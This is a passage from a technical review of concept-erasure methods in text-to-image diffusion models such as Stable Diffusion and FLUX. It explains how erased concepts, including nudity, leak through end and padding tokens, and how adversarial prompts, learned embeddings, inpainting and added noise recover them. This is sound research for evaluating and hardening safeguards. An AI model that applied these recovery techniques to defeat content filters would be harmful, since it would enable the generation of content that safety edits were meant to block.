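*Padding Tone* does not cover Stable Diffusion 1.x, the family in which researchers have tested most attention-based erasure. The padding in these models seems to carry content, although their encoder is frozen and by this pattern their padding should be empty. It repeats the end token, which CLIP trained to summarise text. In *TRCE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors at all the end-token positions of a prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that they carry similar meanings. Yi and colleagues also found an effect when they varied the number of end tokens. The results for Stable Diffusion 2 are therefore a poor guide to the models on which MACE was tested.

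### Why suppressing the padding is difficult

Including the end and padding tokens in the attention loss could reduce this leakage, and Forget-Me-Not's code offers this option for the end token. But these tokens carry information about every concept in the prompt. In "a bird and a car", removing attention from the padding to erase the bird would also weaken the car.

Magnet shows this mixing in the attention maps. For a prompt with a bird and a car, the maps of the two nouns did not overlap, but the maps of the padding tokens covered both objects. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to manipulate one concept separately in the padding. They think the same mixing causes some familiar errors in image generation, such as colours that move from one object to another.

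Zhuang and colleagues found that padding vectors become less similar to the first end token further along the sequence, and that the similarity falls faster for "blue apple" than for "red chair". *STEDiff* reports that it also falls faster for a complex prompt than for the simple clauses inside it. Training on "a photo of a dog" may therefore prepare a model badly for the padding that follows a long description.

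Another objection to suppressing the padding is that images need it. *Magnet* and *STEDiff* both make this point, based on earlier studies, including one by Li and colleagues. But *Padding Tone* found that clean pads worked as well as the originals in Stable Diffusion 2, and that Stable Diffusion XL produced consistent images even without padding. Some models evidently need no prompt information in the padding. For these models, replacing the padding with neutral vectors would be safer than lowering its attention weights, but their padding also leaks the least.

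To stop colours from moving between objects, Magnet adds the wanted colour to each noun's vector and subtracts the others. It does not change the padding. In a manual check on prompts with two coloured objects, attribute accuracy rose from 59.1 per cent with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 74.0 per cent with Magnet, while the share of requested objects that appeared rose only from 65.8 to 68.6 per cent. This comparison favours attributes because Magnet aims mainly at colours, but it fits the finding of Yi and colleagues that words have more control over attributes than over objects.

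### Prompts that never name the target

Some prompts describe a concept without naming it. For example, "a photo of woman without clothes" has no target token for a "nudity" attention loss to suppress. Chen and colleagues used this prompt, and the same prompt with "man", to locate the unnamed concept.

They generated images while setting the cross-attention maps of varying numbers of end tokens to zero. The model drew a clothed person when all of these maps were zero, but the nudity returned when one or two end tokens were left in place. The words' own tokens evidently supplied the person but not the meaning of the whole phrase, which seems to have reached the image through the end tokens.

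The prompt has six words, so about 70 positions hold end tokens, and one or two of them were enough. Adding only the first end token to an attention loss could leave the same information in dozens of others. However, the demonstration covers one phrase and two kinds of person, and the results might differ for an implied object or celebrity.

Chen and colleagues note that people often express unwanted content through metaphor or association, without the obvious keywords. They tested 931 I2P prompts tagged "sexual". NudeNet detected exposed body parts in 34.69 per cent of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 7.09 per cent after MACE.

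MACE therefore affects much more than the words it targets, even though it cannot find an unnamed concept in a prompt. Its altered matrices also process the end tokens, which summarize the prompt, and the summary of an explicit prompt probably resembles the vectors MACE trained on. This spillover is hard to control and can also be too weak. In Wei and colleagues' test on objects, MACE erased far less when a long description replaced the object's name.

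### Editing what the end token contributes

TRCE's first stage applies the closed-form calculation from MACE's refinement to the end token, changing the key and value its vector produces. Chen and colleagues write pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept, with "nudity" in one and "a person wearing clothes" in the other. The calculation gives the end token in the first prompt roughly the same key and value as the end token in the second.

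This avoids part of the mixing problem because both prompts in a pair describe the same setting, so the edited end token can keep its information about the garden or the beach and lose only the nudity. Chen and colleagues edit just the first end token of each prompt, reasoning that the others are similar and that the matrices apply to all of them.

They compared this with using the same calculation to edit the words that name the concept. The table shows the percentage of prompts that still produced exposed body parts. The adversarial column averages the results over four published collections of prompts that other researchers optimised to get past safeguards.

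| Tokens edited | I2P prompts (%) | Adversarial prompts (%) | CLIP score on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming words only | 22.8 | 53.09 | 30.71 |
| End token only | 5.05 | 9.79 | 30.69 |
| Both | 6.34 | 10.27 | 30.35 |

Editing the end token worked much better and barely lowered the CLIP score. Also editing the naming words did not help further. Of the experiments on erased models, this one gives the most direct evidence that erasure should not concentrate on the name's position. But the edit was closed-form and targeted explicit content, so a similar comparison with an attention loss could turn out differently.

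The method needs many phrasings of the target concept. Chen and colleagues used a language model to generate 20 synonyms for the target and put each into 15 sentence templates, making 300 prompts. With only one synonym, 57.38 per cent of the adversarial prompts succeeded, and with only one template, 50.91 per cent did. Both rates are close to the rate from editing the naming words. An end token's vector changes with every prompt, while a name's vector is fairly stable, so a few examples cannot represent all the ways an end token may encode nudity.

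Even with 300 prompts, the model still generates some explicit images after the first stage, so TRCE adds a second stage. This stage trains the layers that process the image, which are the self-attention layers and the cross-attention query matrices, and leaves the cross-attention key and value matrices unchanged. Training uses the first half of the denoising steps. The loss compares the altered model's noise prediction with the original model's predictions for the unwanted prompt and its safe counterpart, and moves it towards the safe one.

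The next table gives the results for each collection of prompts, again as the percentage that produced exposed body parts.

| Model | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 34.69 | 79.00 | 84.00 | 59.49 | 57.75 | 30.97 |
| MACE | 7.09 | 10.60 | 8.00 | 10.13 | 11.27 | 28.84 |
| TRCE, first stage | 5.05 | 7.80 | 8.00 | 11.39 | 11.97 | 30.69 |
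| TRCE, second stage | 13.86 | 35.00 | 48.00 | 26.76 | 35.00 | 31.04 |
| TRCE, both stages | 1.29 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.27 | 0.70 | 30.71 |

The first stage of TRCE is about as robust as MACE, slightly better on some collections and slightly worse on others, but it has a clearer advantage in what it preserves. That advantage grows when the target is all seven categories of harmful content in I2P, where MACE's CLIP score falls to 21.66 and TRCE's first stage scores 30.43.

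Most of the additional robustness comes from combining the stages. Training only the image layers does much less, which Chen and colleagues attribute to unwanted content from the prompt that keeps entering at later steps. Editing only the text side leaves a remainder that the image layers can apparently help remove, which suggests that some of the concept gets past even a good correction of the end tokens.

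Chen and colleagues also tried TRCE on two artists, using GPT-4o to judge the style of the images. The share recognised as Van Gogh fell from 95 to 20 per cent, and recognition of other styles fell from 95 to 85 per cent. These figures are rough because each artist had 20 prompts, but they indicate that the end token matters for styles too.

The robustness figures come from fixed lists of adversarial prompts, and nobody searched for new ones against the finished TRCE model. A low rate on a fixed list does not rule out a high rate under a fresh search. MACE, for example, let through 11.27 per cent of the published UnlearnDiff prompts, compared with 92 per cent when Chatthee and colleagues ran the attack itself, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

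### Aligning the words inside the text encoder

All the edits so far leave the text encoder unchanged and try to make the denoiser respond differently to the encoded prompt. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead train the text encoder and freeze the denoiser, to keep the concept out of the encoded prompt.

TEA also starts from pairs of prompts. A language model rewrites each unsafe prompt as a safe one, so "a topless woman in garden" becomes "a woman in summer dress in garden", for example. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to classify encoded tokens by which kind of prompt they came from. The text encoder is trained against it, changing the encoded tokens of the unsafe prompt until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them from those of the safe one. A further loss keeps the encoding of the safe prompts close to the original, since the encoder could otherwise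 succeed by making the safe prompts resemble the unsafe ones.

This training covers every position except the padding. Aligning only the words that express the concept, such as "topless", would be narrower. With CLIP, it would not directly constrain "woman", "garden" or the end token, which come later and can hold copies of the concept. With T5, the opening "a" could hold a copy too. Aligning the other positions as well applies the loss to these copies and avoids having to decide which words carry the concept, which is hardest when no word names it.

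Farashah and colleagues support the approach with a bound on how often the concept can still appear:

R_concept ≤ R_safe + ½ d

R_concept and R_safe are the probabilities that the altered model shows the concept when given a prompt that asks for it and a safe prompt, respectively. The term d measures how well a classifier can separate the two kinds of encoded prompt. It is twice the largest gap that any classifier in a chosen family achieves between its acceptance rates for the two kinds. If safe prompts show the concept in 1 per cent of images and the largest gap is 10 percentage points, the concept can appear in at most 11 per cent of images from the prompts that ask for it.

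The bound applies to the entire encoded prompt, since that is what the denoiser receives, but TEA's discriminator evaluates tokens one at a time and skips the padding. Two prompts could pass this check and still differ in a combination of tokens or in the padding. The bound also covers only prompts like those in the training pairs, and an adversarial prompt may look very different. The bound is a reason to expect alignment to help, but it does not guarantee that the trained model is robust.

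Farashah and colleagues report that TEA resists adversarial prompts better than the methods they compared it with on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also report that it had the lowest attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where T5 supplies part of the prompt's encoding. TEA takes seconds to train and does not slow image generation.

Padding is the most obvious route for leakage in Stable Diffusion 1.x. Its vectors come from the same encoder, so they will change with it, but no term in the loss specifically removes the concept from them. In Chen and colleagues' example, one or two end tokens were enough to bring the concept back. Generating images from the padding alone, as *Padding Tone* does, would show whether enough of the concept remains there after TEA to appear in an image.

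## Image self-attention and models with joint attention

Residual information about the target concept enters the image through cross-attention and can then spread, because image self-attention passes features between positions without using the prompt. A trace of the concept at a few positions could therefore grow into the whole object. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the information can also spread through the text tokens, because they too change inside the denoiser.

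### A signal's path through one U-Net block

In Stable Diffusion 1.x, an attention block of the U-Net applies image self-attention, then cross-attention, then a feed-forward layer. Each layer adds its output to the features it receives. Leaving out normalisation and output projections, the features hᵢ at image position i change in three steps:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + Σₘ Sᵢₘ U hₘ

h″ᵢ = h′ᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

h‴ᵢ = h″ᵢ + F(h″ᵢ)

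Here Sᵢₘ is the self-attention weight that position i gives to position m, U is the self-attention value matrix, and F is the feed-forward layer. As before, Aᵢⱼ and vⱼ are the cross-attention weights and values of the text tokens. Within the block, only self-attention moves features between positions. Cross-attention adds information from the text tokens, and the feed-forward layer transforms each position separately.

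Suppose an animal's outline covers 64 positions of a 16 by 16 grid, and the end and padding tokens add 0.10 units of dog content to each of eight of those positions. In the next block, each of the 64 positions places 40 per cent of its self-attention weight on those eight. If U passes the content on unchanged, every position gains 0.04 units, so the eight now hold 0.14 units each and the other 56 hold 0.04 each. The total rises from 0.80 to 3.36 units, and no text token contributes to the rise. These numbers are invented, and a real value matrix could weaken or strengthen the signal.

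The cross-attention layer then computes its queries from the altered features. Positions that now look slightly like a dog may match the end tokens' keys better and draw more dog content from them. After the last block, the noise prediction changes the latent, so the next denoising step starts from a latent that already contains a faint dog.

### Why the text maps do not train this route

MACE leaves the self-attention weights unchanged, as does Forget-Me-Not when it trains only cross-attention. The self-attention layers therefore keep whatever they learned about completing an ear or a patch of fur from its surroundings.

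Forget-Me-Not can also train the whole U-Net, which gives the self-attention weights a gradient. As with the cross-attention values, this gradient arrives only through the queries of later cross-attention maps, so the loss can fall while the features still form a dog. If the model draws the dog entirely from the padding tokens, the loss could be zero.

TRCE's second stage trains self-attention more directly, but it also trains the cross-attention queries, so self-attention alone may not explain its gain in robustness.

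### What the two kinds of map contain

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, tested how much cross-attention and self-attention maps each reveal about the picture. They generated images from prompts such as "a red car" and "a horse standing in the park", using ten colours and ten animals, and trained a small classifier to name the colour or animal from the attention maps alone. If the classifier succeeds, the maps must contain information about the category.

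The table averages their results over seven layers and over the five animals and five colours they list individually. Guessing among ten categories would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

| Map given to the classifier | Animals (%) | Colours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, the animal or colour word | 95 | 84 |
| Self-attention | 50 | 10 |
| Cross-attention, the word "car" | – | 43 |
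| Cross-attention, the word "a" | – | 10 |

Animals can be identified from the self-attention maps about half the time, but colours no better than chance. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shape. Positions on the same animal attend to one another, so the maps trace its outline, and the strongest component of a horse's self-attention map looks like a horse. Outlines don't help identify colour, since a red car and a green car have the same outline.

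However, the classifier received only the weights Sᵢₘ. Self-attention transfers the products U hₘ, which can include colour and texture. The chance-level result for colours therefore means that the pattern of attention does not depend on colour, but it does not rule out that self-attention spreads colour.

The last two rows fit CLIP's causal mask, since "a" comes before the colour word and "car" comes after it.

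A classifier can find information that the denoiser never uses, so the researchers also took the self-attention maps from one image and inserted them while the model generated another from a different prompt. When they inserted the maps in every layer, the new image kept so much of the old structure that the edit failed. When they inserted them only in layers 4 to 14, the new image kept the layout and the new object appeared. Self-attention maps can evidently preserve an object's shape even when the prompt describes something else.

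Image editors still use cross-attention and self-attention for these separate purposes. *Face Time Traveller* (2026), for example, uses cross-attention to change the background and self-attention for changes such as a new action.

The exchange experiment gives suggestive but indirect evidence about erasure, because its maps came from a run in which the unedited model had drawn the object in full, and nobody supplies such maps to an erased model. No published study seems to isolate self-attention leakage after attention suppression. Saha and colleagues found scattered attention in failed erasures, but in the maps of words rather than in self-attention. A direct test would find the positions where residual information enters an erased model, stop the other positions from attending to them, and count how often the target still appears.

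### What changes with joint attention

According to *GEM*, an erasure method for newer generators, erasure research has struggled to keep up with the move away from U-Nets. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use transformers without separate cross-attention layers. They also predict a velocity, the direction from the clean picture towards pure noise, instead of the noise itself.

FLUX represents a 512 by 512 pixel image as 1,024 image tokens, each covering a two-by-two patch of the latent. *EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs these with 256 text tokens from T5. Each attention head joins the image and text queries into one list, does the same with the keys, and computes a single 1,280 by 1,280 matrix of weights. Each row corresponds to a token that attends, and each column to a token being attended to.

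The part of this matrix with image rows and text columns corresponds to a cross-attention map. Gao and colleagues confirmed that a word's column still shows where its object appears. But each row's weights now sum to one over text and image tokens together, so if training lowers the weight on "dog", some of that weight can move to other image tokens. Image positions then attend more to each other.

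The text rows make a larger difference, because each text token absorbs content from the other text tokens and from the picture, whereas a U-Net's encoded prompt stays fixed. Suppose "sunset" attends to "airplane" with weight 0.10 in one block, and an image token attends to "sunset" with weight 0.20 in the next. If the value matrices pass the content on unchanged, 2% of the content of "airplane" reaches that image token even if the image never attends to "airplane". Padding tokens can pick up content in the same way. A loss on the image's attention to the target therefore no longer covers every path by which the target's token can affect the image.

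FLUX also uses a CLIP embedding of the prompt, combined with the timestep, to modulate the features in its blocks. This path does not appear in any attention map. If the prompt names the target concept, the embedding probably carries some information about it.

### Setting a column to zero

Before training anything, Gao and colleagues tried suppressing a concept directly. For the prompt "A child is kicking soccer", they set the columns belonging to "soccer" to zero while FLUX generated the image, which removed the football.

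The erased concept came back when the prompt contained "soccerrs", and a logo returned when it contained "Nikke" instead of "Nike". These failures are weak evidence about what happens inside the network, because the filter catches only the exact spelling.

When a prompt contained the target's name more than once, Gao and colleagues zeroed the attention columns of every occurrence, and the concept still appeared. Zeroing these columns is therefore not enough to erase a concept in FLUX. As Gao and colleagues define it, the operation stops both text and image tokens from attending to the name, so the name's own tokens should have no way to pass on their content. But T5 may already have copied the concept into other tokens, and the CLIP embedding bypasses the operation. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and the evidence consists of sample images from an otherwise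 unaltered model.

### EraseAnything's loss and training

EraseAnything turns the same operation into a training objective. Its attention loss is

L_attn = Σⱼ Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ

where j runs over the target tokens and i over the rows. Gao and colleagues write the loss with the whole column, so it also discourages other text tokens from attending to the target. That addresses the copying from "airplane" to "sunset" inside the denoiser, though not the copies that T5 made earlier.

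EraseAnything's loss adds the attention weights themselves, while Forget-Me-Not and MACE add their squares. For a single weight a, the gradient on the target's score is a(1 − a) instead of 2a²(1 − a). When the weight falls from 0.15 to 0.015, this gradient shrinks about ninefold, compared with 86-fold for the squared loss, so EraseAnything keeps reducing small weights for longer.

A second term adapts ESD to velocities. In the notation of *EraseAnything++*, a 2026 extension by an overlapping team, it trains the prediction for the target prompt c towards

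v(∅) − η [v(c) − v(∅)]

where v is the original model's prediction, ∅ is the empty prompt and η sets the strength. With η = 1, the setting in EraseAnything, the new prediction should lie as far from the empty prompt's prediction as the old one did, in the opposite direction.

In EraseAnything, Gao and colleagues train LoRA additions to the matrices that produce the text tokens' queries and keys, which changes which tokens attend to which. They leave the value matrices, which determine what a token contributes, unchanged because they found them too numerically sensitive. However, the push–pull objective of Chatthee and colleagues, which acts on keys and values, worked in a small test on FLUX.

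At first the training overfitted to the target's position in the prompt, so the researchers shuffled the words at every iteration. They justify this with examples in which FLUX generated similar images from scrambled prompts. But they also note that the results for a nude figure switched between explicit and ordinary images, so word order evidently has some effect.

A preservation update follows each erasure update. One of its terms trains the model to reproduce 6 to 10 images generated from a fixed prompt. That prompt contains both the target and the content to keep, as in "a nude girl", so the term may partly counteract the erasure.

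The other preservation term, the reverse self-contrastive loss, compares attention maps. GPT-4o supplies three unrelated concepts and a dictionary tool supplies a synonym, because T5's vectors for single words are a poor guide to meaning. (The words T5 places nearest to "nude" are "lean", "deer" and "girl".) The stated aim is to make the target's map resemble those of the unrelated concepts and differ from the synonym's. The printed formula is

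L_rsc = log [Σₖ exp(F·Fₖ/τ) / exp(F·F_syn/τ)]

where F, Fₖ and F_syn are the attention features of the target, an unrelated concept and the synonym, and τ is 0.07. Minimising this expression would do the reverse, since it falls as F becomes more like F_syn. The sign is presumably a misprint. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) also describes the aim as pushing the target's features away from the synonym's.

### What EraseAnything achieves

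Gao and colleagues tested nudity erasure with the prompts and detector from MACE's experiment, and used 10,000 MS-COCO captions to measure the effect on ordinary images.

| Model | Exposed parts detected | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev], unedited | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| ESD | 506 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 29.52 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 | 30.24 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 |

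EraseAnything removed two-thirds of the detections with little harm to ordinary images. UCE removed slightly more but damaged those images badly. The comparison is not quite fair to the older methods, because Gao and colleagues applied them to the queries and keys in FLUX, so UCE and MACE could not edit the values as they normally do.

In another test, the team erased ten objects, ten abstract concepts such as artistic styles, and ten relationships such as a kiss. CLIP still recognised 12.5 per cent of the objects, 21.1 per cent of the abstract concepts and 18.4 per cent of the relationships. With synonyms, these figures rose to 18.6, 24.7 and 19.3 per cent. Recognition of other concepts stayed at 90 per cent or above.

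An ablation on 50 erased and 50 retained celebrities, with each erasure trained separately, gives some idea of what the attention loss contributes.

| Loss terms | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Retained celebrities recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD and attention | 15.3 | 82.1 |
| ESD and reconstruction | 20.5 | 77.9 |
| ESD and contrastive | 16.1 | 85.6 |
| Attention and contrastive | 18.6 | 81.7 |
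| Attention, reconstruction and contrastive | 15.8 | 80.2 |
| All four | 14.9 | 88.5 |

Removing the ESD term from the full method raises recognition of the erased celebrities by less than one point. The ablation has no run that removes only the attention term, and none that uses the attention term alone. Gao and colleagues write that adding the attention loss to ESD sharply improved the erasure, but the table has no row for ESD by itself. The ablation shows that a combination of losses that includes the attention loss can be effective, but not how much the attention loss contributes.

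A later comparison in *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which erased ten different groups of three objects from FLUX, is less favourable. On average, a method it labels EA, presumably EraseAnything, left 21 per cent of the targets recognisable, compared with 88 per cent before erasure. Accuracy on other concepts was 55 per cent. ESD left 23 per cent of the targets recognisable and scored 69 per cent on other concepts, so it erased about as much with less damage. These figures come from a paper presenting a competing method, but Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that EraseAnything is weak at erasing several concepts together. It combines its LoRA additions by a normalised sum, which dilutes each one, and they report difficulty with ten or more concepts. They also cannot set the strength of an erasure in advance.

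*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) later recovered concepts that several methods had erased from FLUX and concluded that the methods had suppressed only surface signals.

### From images to video

EraseAnything++ keeps the attention loss but replaces the alternating updates with one objective, L_e + λL_p, where L_e measures erasure and L_p measures preservation. The weight λ changes automatically during training. If a step raises L_p by more than a set tolerance, λ increases, so the next step gives more weight to preserving other concepts. If preservation is not getting worse, λ falls towards zero and the objective becomes mostly erasure.

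The extension also covers Open-Sora, a video generator whose temporal attention lets frames exchange features as image positions do in self-attention. According to *EraseAnything++*, a concept erased from the first frame can reappear in later ones through these layers, so the method cleans the first frame and averages the attention loss over all frames. The claim that temporal attention carries the concept between frames is probably the closest published one to leakage through image self-attention. The reappearance alone would not prove it, because every frame also has access to the prompt.

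### Giving the attention a destination

Schechter and colleagues use an eraser token to receive the attention taken from the target. In each layer, its key starts as a scaled copy of the target's key. They then train it on ten prompts written by GPT-5 and ten images that FLUX generated from those prompts.

FLUX stays frozen, so unless changes in earlier layers have altered the queries, the eraser can reduce the target's weight within a layer only by adding a term to the softmax denominator. This term reduces all the other weights at a position by the same proportion. If the eraser takes half the weight there, "Spiderman", "skyscraper" and the neighbouring image tokens each keep half of what they had. This is presumably why the objective needs a term for the other words' maps. It has no such term for attention between image tokens, which only the reconstruction term protects.

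As in MACE, someone must choose the neutral concept that replaces the target. Schechter and colleagues chose a cat to replace Pikachu and a hammer to replace a chain saw.

The eraser also stays in place when the prompt does not name the target. Image features that match its key can attend to it regardless of the wording, so it might work on a prompt such as "A masked hero scaling a wall". But the erasure loss counts only attention from image tokens, so other text tokens can still absorb content from "Spiderman" and pass it on. EraseAnything's loss covers this path.

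The experiments include ten characters, ten objects and five celebrities. Each has eight direct prompts, and each character and object also has two prompts that describe it indirectly. The target's recognition accuracy after erasure was 0.141, where lower is better. This overall figure does not show how many of the indirect prompts succeeded.

The supplement to *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* also applies the trained erasers to versions of FLUX fine-tuned on other images. On ten targets, accuracy was 0.20 before the fine-tuning and 0.194 after. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the team found that concepts erased by other methods did not reliably return in FLUX after fine-tuning either. When the model repaints part of an existing picture, the erasure is stronger if the mask covers more of the target, as expected if the part left visible guides the repainting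 through attention between image tokens.

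## Tests of whether the concept is removed or only harder to call up

If a model draws something else when the prompt asks for a dog, it may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or the word "dog" may no longer make it draw them. The picture looks the same either way. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues note in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) that an unedited model also draws a coherent picture for a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk". We would therefore expect a coherent picture without a dog even if only the word had lost its effect.

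To test whether a concept has been removed or is only harder to call up, researchers give the edited model an input other than the concept's name and count how often the concept still appears in the images. These inputs have included learned embeddings, adversarial prompts, descriptions, parts of pictures and altered noise. Only some of these experiments included Forget-Me-Not or MACE.

### Avoidance and removal

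Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, a different team from the one that built MACE, describe two ways erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit steers generation away from the target when a user prompts for it but may leave what the network has learned about the target intact. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to produce the target at all.

The sampler's formula helps to separate them. At each step it combines two noise predictions,

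ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) + α [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)]

where c is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt and α sets the strength of the guidance. Avoidance mainly changes the bracket, which is the prompt's contribution. Removal also changes the first term, so that the target becomes unlikely even without a prompt. In the abstract of the conference version, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues accordingly define removal as a lower "unconditional likelihood" of the target. In an earlier workshop paper, Bau, Hegde and Cohen and their co-authors describe avoidance as disrupting the model's ability to follow text, which amounts to weaker prompt grounding.

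Forget-Me-Not and MACE look like avoidance by design. Their losses measure attention to the target tokens, and an empty prompt has no target tokens.

Tests that don't use the concept's name can help distinguish removal from redirection. If the method only steers generation away from the target, a learned embedding should be able to bring it back, and so should giving the model part of a picture of it to complete. Adding noise during generation might also move the latent off the redirected path to a point from which the model generates the target. If the target has been removed, none of these methods should work. Removal should also damage neighbouring concepts more than redirection does, because it makes images that resemble the target less likely too.

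The replacement images should also vary more after avoidance than after removal. After removal, the prompt still steers generation towards the target, so the model should produce the nearest thing it can, and much the same thing each time. Under avoidance, generation varies because the prompt no longer steers it in any particular direction.

### Seven erasure methods under the same probes

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested seven methods for erasing ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE and ESD-x change only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u applies ESD's training to the rest of the U-Net. RECE repeats a closed-form edit of the cross-attention weights for embeddings that still produce the target. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains against them. The task-vector method trains a model to draw the target more readily, then moves the weights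 in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to raise the model's error on pictures of the target.

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the target concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that were not meant to be erased. UnlearnDiff is the attack that searches for prompts.

| Method | Name in prompt | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiff | Original model draws first 5 of 50 steps | Original model draws first 10 | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
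|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

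The unedited model draws the targets recognisably in 78.0 per cent of images. After UCE, a learned embedding brings them back in 71.2 per cent, close to the unedited rate, although the result for the plain name suggested that the erasure was almost complete. Gradient ascent fits the removal account, since no probe brings the target back in more than 6.5 per cent of images, but the edited model also fails on nearly half of the images of unrelated concepts.

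Running five early steps with the original model is enough to restore the target in 42.7 per cent of UCE's images and 37.8 per cent of ESD-x's. Those steps set the image's overall shape, so the original model probably supplies the outline and the erased model fills in the detail.

A model that resists one probe may not resist another. RECE produces the erased concept for only 7.2 per cent of UnlearnDiff's prompts, but does so in 36.5 per cent of cases when it finishes pictures that the original model began. STEREO resists this second probe when the original model has run five steps, but less well when it has run ten.

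The figures for added noise should be discounted somewhat because, for each prompt, the researchers generated 24 images at different noise settings and kept the one that CLIP matched best to the target. This selection would raise the rate somewhat even if the noise had no effect. The researchers also sketch a proof that adding noise gives the target a nonzero probability of appearing. The proof assumes that the erased network still produces a weak signal of the target from some latents, but whether it does is uncertain for any given method. The proof also doesn't establish a minimum for that probability.

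In the inpainting test, the researchers covered the centre of a picture of the target with a white square, about a fifth of the image, and had the model fill it in. The classifier recognised the target in 69.1 per cent of the results from both UCE and ESD-x and 61.7 per cent of those from gradient ascent, compared with 77.7 per cent for the unedited model. These rates are less informative than they look because the classifier judged the whole picture, where much of the original object could still be visible.

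CLIP scores for the filled area alone avoid this problem. They fell from 29.5 in the unedited model to 26.9 for UCE, 26.8 for ESD-x and 24.8 for gradient ascent. But ESD-u scored 23.9, lower than gradient ascent, even though it behaved like the avoidance methods on the other probes. The task-vector method, which had resisted learned embeddings, filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Inpainting therefore does not separate the methods as clearly as the two accounts suggest.

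The replacement images fit the accounts better. As the erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to converge on one alternative, while both versions of ESD produced more varied images. Images from gradient ascent also matched the target's name better than those from any other method, with a CLIP score of 24.3, although the classifier hardly ever recognised the target in them. Both results would be expected if the replacement were a near neighbour of the target. The same test would not be very informative about MACE, because its user chooses a replacement concept in advance.

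For the conference version, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues added a probe in which a classifier, trained to recognise the target in latents, steers generation towards it. Traces of the target reappeared even in models that had resisted other probes. However, the classifier has learned what the target looks like, so it may be the source of part of what returns. The researchers conclude that most existing erasure techniques rely on avoidance.

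This study tested neither Forget-Me-Not nor MACE, so its findings apply to them only by analogy. The closest methods it tested are UCE and ESD-x, which edit the same layers.

The analogy could fail for partial completion. UCE's calculation uses no images, whereas both attention losses train on noisy pictures of the target. MACE concentrates on the less noisy steps, where the picture already resembles the target, much like a half-finished image from the original model. MACE might therefore resist this probe better than UCE.

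### Learned embeddings and Forget-Me-Not

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested Forget-Me-Not directly in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. It was one of seven methods they examined, which they believed were all that existed for Stable Diffusion by September 2023. They ran Forget-Me-Not's public code on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then applied textual inversion to the erased models.

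When Forget-Me-Not was prompted with the plain names of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, a face detector recognised the right person in 0.3 per cent of its images. With the learned embeddings as prompts, that rose to 47.0 per cent, compared with 90.9 per cent for the original model. The next table gives the results for ten objects.

| Object | Original model (%) | Forget-Me-Not, name (%) | Forget-Me-Not, learned embedding (%) |
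|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 96.2 | 2.0 | 93.4 |
| Gas pump | 76.6 | 7.8 | 80.4 |
| Golf ball | 96.2 | 22.6 | 74.4 |
| Garbage truck | 83.2 | 6.4 | 69.6 |
| Tench (a fish) | 79.6 | 0.4 | 60.6 |
| French horn | 99.3 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Cassette player | 6.4 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| Chain saw | 68.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Church | 79.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| English springer (a dog) | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 77.9 | 3.9 | 44.6 |

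Results vary widely around the average of 44.6 per cent. Six objects return in 59 to 93 per cent of images, while the chain saw, the church and the springer never return. Even before editing, the model could hardly draw a cassette player. Textual inversion can recover churches from other edited models, as it did in 82.2 per cent of images from the model edited with UCE.

Forget-Me-Not may have removed these three objects, or its training may have wrecked the models, as it did in Tu and colleagues' experiment. The recovery rates do not distinguish a model that has lost only churches from one that can no longer draw anything. Testing the same three models' accuracy on other objects would show which happened.

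Forget-Me-Not also erased objects far better here than in the tests by MACE's team and by Wei and colleagues. One plausible reason is that the tests used different numbers of training steps.

Recovering an erased concept through textual inversion shows that the model kept it only if the inversion isn't teaching the concept afresh. Pham and colleagues checked this in two ways. They compared concepts that were well represented in Stable Diffusion's training data with concepts that were probably missing from it. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one class out of the training data for one of them. In both experiments, textual inversion worked much worse for concepts that the training had not covered. A high recovery rate is therefore reasonable evidence that the model still holds the concept, at least when the target is as specific as a parachute.

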